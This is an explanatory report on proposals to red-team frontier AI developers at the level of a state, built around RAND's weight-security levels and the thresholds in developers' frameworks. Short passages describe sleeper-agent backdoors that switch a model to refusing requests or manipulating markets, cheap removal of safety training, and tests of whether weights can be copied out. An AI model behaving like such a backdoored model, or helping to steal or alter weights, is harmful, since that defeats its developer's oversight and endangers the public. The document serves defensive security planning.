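# Proposals for state-grade red teaming of frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

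## What state-grade red teaming means for an AI developer

State-grade red teaming is an authorised attack on an organisation by a team whose skill, tools, time and money approach those of a capable intelligence service. Since 2023, security researchers, think tanks and US policymakers have proposed such attacks on frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The aim is to find out whether a foreign state could steal or alter a developer's most valuable assets, and to fix any weaknesses before one exploits them.

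### What a state would want from a developer

A trained AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, called them the crown jewels of an AI company because they combine everything that is expensive about building a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid the training costs but would still have to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

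Theft also ends the developer's control over how its model is used. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse a request or close an account, but it can do neither to someone running a stolen copy. Safety training offers little protection then. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish described how his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

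Instead of stealing a model's weights, a state might modify them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) gives the example of an adversary that plants a backdoor in peacetime for use in war. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (Miyazono) describes a model that behaves normally until a phrase or condition triggers it, after which it might refuse requests or manipulate stock prices. RAND's 2024 analysis covers only theft and copying, so a developer that rates well on its scale may still be vulnerable to tampering. Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation (2026) counts both theft and malicious modification of weights as a "critical safety incident".

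Attackers can target the techniques and know-how behind AI models as well as the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's method to cover these. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer can watch for the transfer of a frontier model's weights because they fill terabytes, but an employee can give away an insight in conversation.

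Distillation is a form of copying that requires no break-in. A rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which it can obtain as a customer. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies named six China-based firms that had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A team that attacks a developer's offices and networks would learn little about this kind of copying.

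### Why an ordinary audit falls short

A security auditor typically works from a list of controls, checking whether staff install updates promptly, who can access each system and how long the company keeps its logs. Many break-ins exploit lapses in these controls, but much of a state's advantage comes from methods the list does not cover. RAND catalogued 38 ways of getting at model weights, including bribery, extortion, placing an agent as a job applicant, wiretaps and tampering with a supplier's equipment. The experts it consulted judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. A state can also use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so an auditor cannot check for them.

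The theft of designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft, one of Ladish's examples, shows that strong security at the centre of a project may not be enough. Chinese attackers first targeted the less secure companies in the project, then used what they gained there to reach others. An audit of only the best-defended contractor would have missed this route.

A lack of known breaches is also weak evidence that a developer is secure. Most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before being discovered, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of an attack's cost are similarly misleading, because a state that already owns the tool pays only the small extra cost of using it again. A defender who assumes that few attackers would spend $500,000 to find or buy a web browser flaw overlooks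 states that already have one.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states. Assessments made without testing are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that the proposals address, which is a good reason to want a practical test.

### Penetration test, red-team exercise and model evaluation

Three activities have similar names. Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, has just trained a new model and keeps its weights in a rented data centre.

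In a **penetration test**, Alder hires a security firm to look for flaws in the software its engineers use to access the weights. Alder and the firm agree on which systems to test and when, and after two weeks Alder has a list of flaws to fix. The firm doesn't examine the data centre's guards or the engineers' home computers, so Alder learns nothing new about them.

In a **red-team exercise**, the attackers receive a goal, such as obtaining a copy of the weights without anyone noticing, and choose their own route within agreed limits. They might deceive an engineer, apply for a job, enter the data centre as maintenance staff or gain access through a supplier, and they would probably combine several of these. Most of Alder's security staff do not know about the exercise, so Alder also learns whether they notice the attack and how they respond.

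In a **model evaluation**, testers record what the model can and will do, for example when asked to find flaws in software or help with a biological weapon. They don't test Alder's locks or networks, so the results don't show how well Alder protects the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be easy for a competent thief to steal.

The word "red-teaming" blurs this last distinction, because AI companies use it both for probing a model with hostile requests and for attacking an organisation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used both senses in testimony to Congress. That testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), lists red-teaming beside penetration testing among the basic controls for securing AI systems, and later among the ways to measure what models can do in cyber operations. Red-teaming can mean testing models even when an intelligence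 agency takes part. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a taskforce for national security testing that included the National Security Agency, and the red-teaming involved was of models.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of defence

Most of the debate uses RAND's scale to define "state-grade". Chapter 4 of RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full. The figures given for each class are its upper limit, so OC4 covers operations more capable than OC3, up to the level that 100 experienced people could match.

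| Class | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer means but significant access |
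| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, with infrastructure and access built over decades |

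Two of the five classes, OC4 and OC5, describe states. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A proposal to test a developer "against a state" therefore needs to specify which class it means.

The budgets also cover only a single operation, not the infrastructure behind it, which is the most expensive part of a state's capability. A private firm that employed 100 people for a year on $10 million would match the staff and budget of an OC4 attack, but it would lack a state's ability to intercept communications and its legal cover.

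To each class corresponds a security level, SL1 to SL5:

- **SL1:** the system can likely stop amateur attempts.
- **SL2:** it can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target.
- **SL3:** it can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** it can likely stop most standard operations by leading state services.
- **SL5:** one could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

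The weaker wording of SL5 is RAND's own, and it fairly reflects how limited certainty is at that level. The requirements are still severe. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 sites that run trained models, calls for purpose-built facilities with strictly separated systems and one-way data links.

RAND defines its OC classes partly by numbers of people and months, and AI is changing what a given number of people can do in a month. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who work faster and across a wider range of targets with fewer resources. A group with OC3 staffing may now be able to do some of what required an OC4 organisation in 2024. If so, RAND could keep the labels but would need to revise the head counts behind them.

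### The US bodies that the proposals name

- The **National Security Agency (NSA)** intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's most sensitive systems.
- Its **AI Security Center** is the NSA office responsible for the security of AI systems.
- **US Cyber Command** is the military command that conducts operations in computer networks.
- The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

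The first three have knowledge of attacking or defending networks at the level of a state. CAISI's main experience is with models.

### The case for the tests

Stripped to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capable states will try to steal or alter frontier models.
2. Developers cannot imitate such an attacker themselves.
3. Developers, left to the market, will spend less on security than the public interest requires.
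4. The government should therefore carry out the test or arrange for somebody else to do so.

Ample evidence supports the claim about states. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. The same article mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Such attackers also target, and sometimes breach, places far better guarded than an AI company. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered tool, Artex, to enter sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

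Nevo argues that commercial penetration testers cannot reproduce the advanced techniques of state operations. Developers have tried to narrow this gap through recruitment. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has a former head of the NSA, Paul Nakasone, on its board, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. These recruits know how intelligence officers think and plan, but they do not bring a service's unused zero-days or its power to intercept communications. Nevo's argument therefore holds for the upper classes of attack, but it is much weaker for OC3, which an experienced private team could imitate well.

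In Nevo's account, the economic premise has two parts. First, a developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromised model could do. A backdoor meant to activate in a war, for example, does the developer no harm in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. On the second point, Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget and cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research could take five years. He thought the market might still get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, because their models are worth a great deal to them. The shortfall is greatest at the highest security levels, which a state-grade test would target.

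The conclusion that government must do the testing is the least well supported part of the argument. Even if the other premises are true, they establish only that someone other than the developer must organise or pay for the test. They do not show that agency staff must do the attacking, and "carry out or arrange" covers very different programmes. A RAND study of how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security standards lists verification of compliance as one foundation of a working regime, alongside clear requirements, capable institutions and enforcement. A test without the other three might produce a secret list of faults and no repairs. An agency that holds such a list also becomes a target for anyone who wants it, and the suspected intrusions at the CIA and FBI raise doubts about whether an agency could keep it safe. The case for government is still strong on access,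 because if a test has to include a state's own techniques, they must come from a state.

### How well developers are protected now

In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. The companies' published plans gave little reason to expect them to improve quickly. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind intended to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

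The latest assessment is hardly better. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on RAND's security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same story but puts both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had reviewed it without access to its internal systems. This makes the exact rating less certain, since outsiders may overlook a strong defence as easily as a weak one.

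Anthropic's own statements, however, support the same conclusion. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company described its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain new zero-days, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of this kind, so the admission is stronger evidence than the reviews.

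Two incidents show what attackers less capable than states have done. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks, about two of which included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights or reached the core networks. The contractors could use the models, which is far from being able to copy them. Still, for anyone worried about an intruder trying to avoid detection, the weeks before the tip are more informative than the 90-minute response. In September, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that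 participants in a bug-hunting programme had used one developer's model to get into another's product.

Developers are responding with tighter physical security. OpenAI has divided its offices into zones with different access rules, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab's building. These measures make a spy's work harder, but nobody can tell how much harder from a description of them.

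### The main proposals by date

Bills in Congress and White House measures apart, these are the main steps:

- **2023:** RAND publishes an interim report on securing model weights.
- **May 2024:** RAND publishes the full report, with red-team requirements attached to its security levels.
- **2025:** Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA.
- **2025:** Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot that includes red-team tests of how leading developers select data and train models.

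*AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that intelligence teams test the security of AI infrastructure while private firms try to poison the models.

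## What the attack must cover: RAND's requirements by security level

Anyone commissioning an attack on a frontier developer has to decide which parts of the company the attackers may target, what help they start with and what counts as a failure. RAND addresses much of this in Appendix B of its 2024 report. For each of the five security levels, the appendix describes a sample system, including its door locks and encryption keys, and lists the tests its owner should run. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also runs every test from the lower levels.

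The requirements are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies. It assigned most defences to the lowest security level whose attackers have a realistic chance of carrying out the attack the defence guards against. Tests don't guard against a particular attack, so RAND based the testing requirements on rounds of discussion with the experts. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is also chief executive of a security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Likely customers for such tests and a possible supplier therefore both helped shape the requirements.

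### SL1 and SL2: reviews and a penetration test

At SL1, the developer's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. Outside testing begins at SL2, where an accredited organisation must review and penetration-test the system before the developer treats it as secure. RAND does not name an accrediting body. The developer also pays outsiders who report flaws, and its security staff send colleagues fake phishing messages to see who falls for them.

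This is close to the ordinary penetration test that the imaginary developer Alder bought in the previous section, and it suits the opportunistic attackers SL2 is meant to stop. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at this level, so a developer learns very little from a clean SL2 report about what its own employees could take.

### SL3: an elite team with inside help

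The test changes character at SL3. A developer at this level has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it did not expect, because they work there, hold a zero-day or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND therefore wants the testers to start with many of the same advantages. Its "advanced red-teaming" has six elements:

- **An elite external team**, able to simulate an attacker of the relevant class. Such teams commonly, though not necessarily, include people with a proven record of finding and exploiting flaws and experience at groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days.
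- **Substantial funding**, enough for complicated attacks.
- **The system's design and code.** Security professionals call this white-box testing.
- **Employee credentials**, so that the team can test what an insider could do.
- **Further access on request**, wherever it would let the team test another part of the system.
- **Special attention to the weights**, meaning the interface through which people and programs use them and the system that checks who those people are.

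The help makes the test more productive because testers who receive the documents on the first day can look for flaws during the months a state can spend working out how a developer's systems fit together. But the developer learns less about how hard it would be for an outsider to learn that much, or whether its guards would notice the attempt. To find that out as well, it needs a second exercise in which the team starts with nothing, which RAND does not ask for.

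The interface deserves attention because at SL3 nobody may read the weights directly. RAND gives researchers three ways to work under that restriction. They can use services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave, or work freely in a sealed room on machines with no outside connection. A certified service must not copy the weights or allow anyone to reconstruct them through repeated use.

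The developer's own security staff run continuous penetration tests alongside the external team's work, and physical access to the buildings is also tested. Physical testing starts at SL3, but in a milder form than at SL4.

### SL4: physical attacks and attempts to move the weights out

SL4 is the first level meant to defend against states. By this level, the developer keeps the weights in a "protected setup", which may be a single machine or a whole data centre, with a few controlled connections to the outside. RAND adds requirements for a red-team attack on the setup's physical security and continuing research into new ways to attack the interface.

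The external team must also have "a proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services". A former intelligence officer who ran operations against a rival service would qualify, and a consultant who has spent ten years expelling state hackers from company networks might too. RAND's wording does not require the officer's experience, though it is worth more if the purpose is to imitate a state. The officer may know methods that nobody outside the service has seen, while the consultant has seen only attacks that somebody caught.

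The other additions test whether information can get out of the protected setup. In the automated version, software inside the setup keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation is flawed. In the manual version, a team starts at the server that holds the weights, searches for ways to get information out and closes the ones it finds. Because both versions start inside, they can test whether the weights can leave without first testing whether an intruder can reach them. An ordinary red-team exercise combines the two tests, so a team that spends its whole budget failing to get in provides no evidence on whether the weights can leave.

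Another SL4 measure is a clear policy that third parties never have access to the weights or the protected setup. This conflicts with using an outside red team, which is a third party and, from SL3 onward, can have any access it needs to test another part of the system. RAND does not resolve the conflict, so whoever drafts a contract has to choose. The developer could have its own staff do the manual test, which would keep the policy intact but lose the independence of an outside team. Or it could write an exception for the testers, which a real spy might then try to exploit.

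### SL5: a permanent search for flaws

At SL5, RAND adds only one red-teaming item, a dedicated group of top specialists that searches for new zero-days and other flaws relevant to the system. The group is again modeled on Project Zero, with an emphasis on protecting weights. It would research products and code, and could do so for years without anyone attacking the developer.

The SL4 tests apply unchanged at SL5, the most demanding level, so a team chosen for the level below would run them. The appendix does not describe testers who could imitate an OC5 operation. RAND considers SL5 out of reach for now and expects developers to need help from the national security community to achieve it. Testing would be a natural part of that help, but RAND does not specify it.

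### Routes that the tests leave out

RAND's list of 38 ways to get at model weights is much broader than its list of tests. The testing requirements cover software, interfaces, login systems, buildings and the misuse of an employee's account. They do not include attempts to bribe an employee, place a candidate in a job or break into a supplier.

Testing with employee credentials fills part of this gap because it shows how much damage a recruited insider could do, but it does not show how hard it would be to recruit one. Recruitment may be easy for a top-priority state operation. RAND's experts put such an operation's chance of success above 80 percent for each of the five human-intelligence methods on the list when the target is an average technology company with basic security. SL4 includes "occasional employee integrity testing", but this is a personnel measure in which the red team has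 no role.

From SL3 upward, RAND requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer, but it attaches no test to that requirement. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Under that arrangement, a test that covered only OpenAI would have missed any copy Microsoft held.

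The requirements also omit tampering, which is outside the 2024 report's scope. A team working strictly to Appendix B would try to steal the weights but have no reason to try changing them. A programme meant to cover backdoors has to add that goal.

### One failed layer fails the system

From SL3 upward, the developer's security team must maintain several independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The team must believe that each layer would keep the weights safe even if all the others had completely failed. Testers examine every layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises because more capable attackers have more zero-days and more unexpected methods, so some of the defences will probably fail.

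Testers can test one layer alone only if the developer switches off the others or gives them a way past. A two-layer system therefore needs two tests, each starting from a different point, and an eight-layer system needs eight. A single attack from outside the building to the server cannot replace these tests, because a team that fails to get past the first layer never reaches the rest.

The rule works well for exposing layers of defense that only appear independent. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and restricts who can log in to the server, but the login system also controls the encryption keys. Testers who are given control of the login system can then decrypt the weights, which shows that the developer effectively had one layer rather than two.

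It is also strict, and becomes stricter as layers are added. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of surviving its test and the layers are independent, a system with two layers passes 81 percent of the time, one with four passes 66 percent and one with eight passes 43 percent. An attacker who must defeat every layer would succeed once in 100 attempts against two layers and once in 100 million against eight. The eight-layer system is therefore the hardest to breach but the most likely to fail the test. Failing at SL5 would mean that the developer had lost some of its safety margin, even if nobody could have stolen anything from it.

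What counts as a layer is less clear. RAND leaves the security team to define its own layers and gives no example. Read literally, the definition requires each layer to stop theft by every route on its own, which is hard to achieve. A guarded building would not qualify, because it would not stop a thief on the network once the network defences had failed. A looser reading would let a developer count the defences along each route, making eight layers much easier to reach. Two developers could then both report four layers and have very different security. An outside team should settle the definition before it starts.

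### A test specification for Alder

Suppose that Alder has 600 employees and stores its model's two terabytes of weights in a rented data centre, on machines that only Alder uses. It wants to test itself at SL3.

Alder begins by defining its two layers. The first is a set of certified services, which are the only way to use the weights, and a rule that two people must approve any change to the services' code. The second is a cap on how much data can leave the servers, plus encrypted disks whose keys Alder keeps elsewhere. The disks need encryption because a cap on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying one away.

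For the first test, Alder lifts the cap and gives the testers the disk keys. They have to get a dummy file of the same size out past the services and the approval rule. For the second, Alder restores the cap and the encryption and gives the testers full control of the services, as if the first layer had failed.

The layer fails this second test if the testers get more data out than a set cap allows. For servers on which researchers can run any code, RAND suggests a yearly cap below 1 percent of the size of the weights. It also advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, because a thief could make do with a compressed copy or part of the model. Alder therefore treats its two terabytes of weights as 200 gigabytes and sets the cap at two gigabytes a year, or 500 megabytes over a three-month test.

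The insider part of the test needs several kinds of account. At SL3, RAND limits output-capped access to 100 people, direct access in the sealed room to 50 and the ability to make copies to 20. Alder gives the testers one account of each kind that it uses, plus the account of an employee with no access to the weights.

If Alder later aims for SL4, the specification changes as follows.

| Item | SL3 | SL4 |
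|---|---|---|
| Outside team | Elite team able to simulate the relevant attacker | The same, plus a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services |
| Information | Design documents and source code | No change |
| Accounts | One for each kind of insider | No change |
| Buildings | Penetration test of the offices and data centre | Also a red-team attack on the setup that holds the weights |
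| Moving weights out | Only as part of the layer tests | Software tries continually, and a team tries by hand from the server |
| Layer tests | Two | Four |
| Alder's own security staff | At least 30 (5 percent of employees) | About 100 |

RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet SL4 and rules out any service that does not give the developer's hardware at least a separate room, so Alder may have to move before the test. Before the test, it must also build a cap into the hardware and apply it to every connection out of the protected setup.

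Alder also needs a third and a fourth layer, and the fourth is harder to find. Confidential computing is a good candidate for the third. A chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that runs approved code, so a thief who controlled the rest of the server would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach, although in 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attack.

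### What RAND leaves to the buyer

Several entries in Alder's specification, including the three months and the dummy file, come from Alder, not RAND. Anyone turning Appendix B into a contract would have to make similar choices.

RAND sets no interval for external red teaming, which is the most expensive part of the testing and the part a developer has most reason to postpone. SL1 requires an annual internal review. SL2 requires a penetration test before the developer calls the system secure, but RAND gives no date for a repeat. At SL3 and SL4, the words "ongoing" and "continuously" apply to the developer's own penetration testing, the research on interfaces and the automated attempts to move weights out, not to the external red team.

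RAND also leaves the size of the effort open. It asks for "substantial" funding and a team that can simulate the relevant attacker, but doesn't specify a budget, a number of testers or a duration. At SL4, that could mean 100 people for a year, which is the upper limit of the OC4 class, or a dozen people with the right background for a month. Both would fit the text, but the second would be a far weaker test.

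The layer rule is the closest thing to a pass mark, but it depends on what counts as the failure of a layer. RAND is unsure whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, and thinks a quarter of them might provide dangerous capabilities in some designs, so it is unclear how to judge a team that removes 5 percent. RAND also doesn't specify whether a layer has failed if the testers get through but guards catch them ten minutes later. A real thief could have sent the file by then, so a sensible contract would judge the result by what data left the building and record detection separately.

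RAND calls the security levels benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and offers them to inform the decisions of security teams. A developer may reach the same goal by other means. RAND defines SL3 by the kind of attacker that the system can likely stop, then lists measures that should achieve this. A company that claims SL3 may have implemented those measures, or it may believe that it meets the definition in its own way and never have hired a red team. A law or contract that requires only "SL3" allows the second approach, so it has to mention red teaming explicitly to require it.

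### Earlier and later work

The 2024 report grew out of a 2023 interim report. VentureBeat's coverage of the interim version highlighted its roughly 40 ways of attacking a developer; the final version lists 38. The testing requirements described here come from the 2024 report, so a proposal that relies on them should cite that version.

The most direct successor is the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and brings together developers, data-centre operators and former officials. It aims to do the slow preparatory work now so that a US developer could switch to SL5 within months of deciding to. The group had about 40 people and a three-year horizon when Thiergart (2025) described it in *Security*, and has since grown to more than 100 people. By its own account, its prospects are uncertain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers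 on their present path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

The group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls and adds guidance for AI developers. It places the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and physically limits how much data can leave each enclave. It also protects more than RAND did in 2024. Its list of assets includes research, software, training inputs and model outputs as well as weights, and it is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. A test based on that list would be considerably broader than one based on Appendix B.

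Yet the SL5 draft contains no control for red teaming or penetration testing. It keeps NIST's general instruction to conduct exfiltration tests, which check whether information can leave, but sets no frequency, so each organisation chooses its own. It also calls for developers to check a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example by confirming that the chips reject unsigned code. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, which is less outside scrutiny than RAND asks for at SL2. They list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

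A reasonable explanation is that this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Later versions will incorporate the controls of existing US government schemes for sensitive and classified systems, and may add testing requirements that way. But a team able to imitate the best intelligence services also takes a long time to recruit and vet, so this version should cover it too. The draft also requires anyone without the highest internal clearance, vendors included, to have an escort at all times in areas that hold protected information. Testers under escort can inspect these areas but cannot secretly break into them, so an outside team would need either an exemption or the clearance, which takes time to obtain.

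The group's next project may offer a way to practise attacks. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice for research trainees, describes a prototype SL5 data centre to be built with frontier developers, where participants will physically test the components. MATS also mentions mock data centres. A red team could attack a mock site without endangering a real model, and repeat the attack after each repair. It would learn less about how staff behave, because staff at a mock site could not be bribed for real secrets.

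In RAND's follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the method from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. They identify 44 ways of obtaining these insights and propose five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. The central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. Formal compartments begin at the third level, and the top two levels may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Like the earlier levels, these describe the protection that a given insight would need against a given attacker, and the developer decides which insights to protect.

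Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' summary of the framework sets no requirements for testers. The 2024 tests would not transfer easily, because a data cap does not stop someone from passing on an insight in conversation, and there may be no file to catch. A better test would give the team access to one researcher's account and measure how much of a complete technique it could piece together from there. This would show the developer whether its compartmentalisation works, although someone who understands the research would have to judge how much the team had obtained.

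## Which AI capabilities should trigger a test

RAND matched its tests to security levels but left open when a developer needs each level. Someone has to decide that, because an attack on the OC4 scale, with up to 100 people working for up to a year, is too large to repeat for every model a company trains. A test could be required when a model gains a dangerous ability, when its training uses more than a set amount of computing power, when its developer signs a federal contract or is added to a list of critical infrastructure, or on a set date.

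### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks and the EU code

The most detailed thresholds are in policies that developers wrote for themselves, to decide how well to protect a model and when to release it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company watches for four kinds of model:

- one that helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons
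- one that replaces the scarce experts needed to create new weapons of this kind
- one with enough access and independence inside an important organisation to commit serious sabotage
- one that automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of top research teams

For each capability, Anthropic lists separately what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends SL4 only for the industry, and only for new weapons and automated research. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to strengthen its safeguards, less careful rivals would set the pace of AI development.

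For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic itself commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its current standard. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. It reasoned that a model that helps novices make known weapons is dangerous mainly when many people can use it without safeguards, and that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to make that possible. This reasoning is sound for this capability, because a state with its own weapons programme gains little from a model that tutors beginners. It would gain much more from a model that finds zero-days or speeds up AI research, and it could keep that model to itself. State-grade tests should therefore be triggered by capabilities that a state would want to steal, but some of the best-known thresholds are based on what a member of the public might do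 with the model.

Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders mainly review documents. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic cuts important details from its public risk report, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment on it publicly. Anthropic chooses these reviewers for their knowledge of model evaluations, so they might spot a weak argument about security but would not find a flaw in the defenses themselves. The closest thing to a test of the company is a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on Anthropic's policy page, to work with outside red teams that would imitate insiders and compromised suppliers (Anthropic, 2026).

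OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help. For High models, OpenAI requires a list of mostly standard security practices, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, but does not name a class of attacker that they must stop. The list includes red-teaming of OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems. Outside auditors check the controls, but the framework does not specify who should do the red-teaming, so OpenAI's own staff could do all of it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

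OpenAI also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian law. The framework lists outside assessments, red-teaming and penetration tests among OpenAI's general security measures but does not tie them to any level of risk, so a more dangerous model would not trigger harder or more frequent tests.

Google DeepMind applies RAND's scale directly. Nevo's criticism of its SL2 target concerned version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, still recommends about SL2 for models that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, but about SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that automate it. DeepMind does not require a test attack by an outside team at any of these levels, and RAND's definition of SL3 does not require one either.

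The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", a class that depends largely on training compute. Each signatory names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures that include red-teaming and, where necessary, independent security reviews, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same aims. Of the four frameworks, the code comes closest to requiring an outside test, but it sets no standard for the testers' skill.

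The code also exempts signatories from protecting a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Other triggers could copy this exemption. Without some way to exempt models, the number that need a state-grade test can only grow.

| Framework | Capability | Security it calls for | Outside attack on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | None: protection only |
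| Anthropic | Replaces experts in creating new ones | Own plan: at least ASL-3. For the industry: about SL4 | None: protection only |
| Anthropic | Automates research | Own plan: security research and full logging of AI development. For the industry: about SL4 | None: protection only |
| OpenAI | High, in any of three areas | A list of standard controls | Red-teaming, possibly by its own staff |
| OpenAI | Critical, in any of three areas | Development halts until OpenAI has set a standard | None specified |
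| Google DeepMind | Helps with weapons or cyberattacks | About SL2 | None: protection only |
| Google DeepMind | Accelerates or automates AI research | About SL3 or SL4 | None: protection only |
| EU code | Any model with systemic risk | Enough to stop the attackers that the signatory names | Red-teaming and outside reviews, or equivalents |

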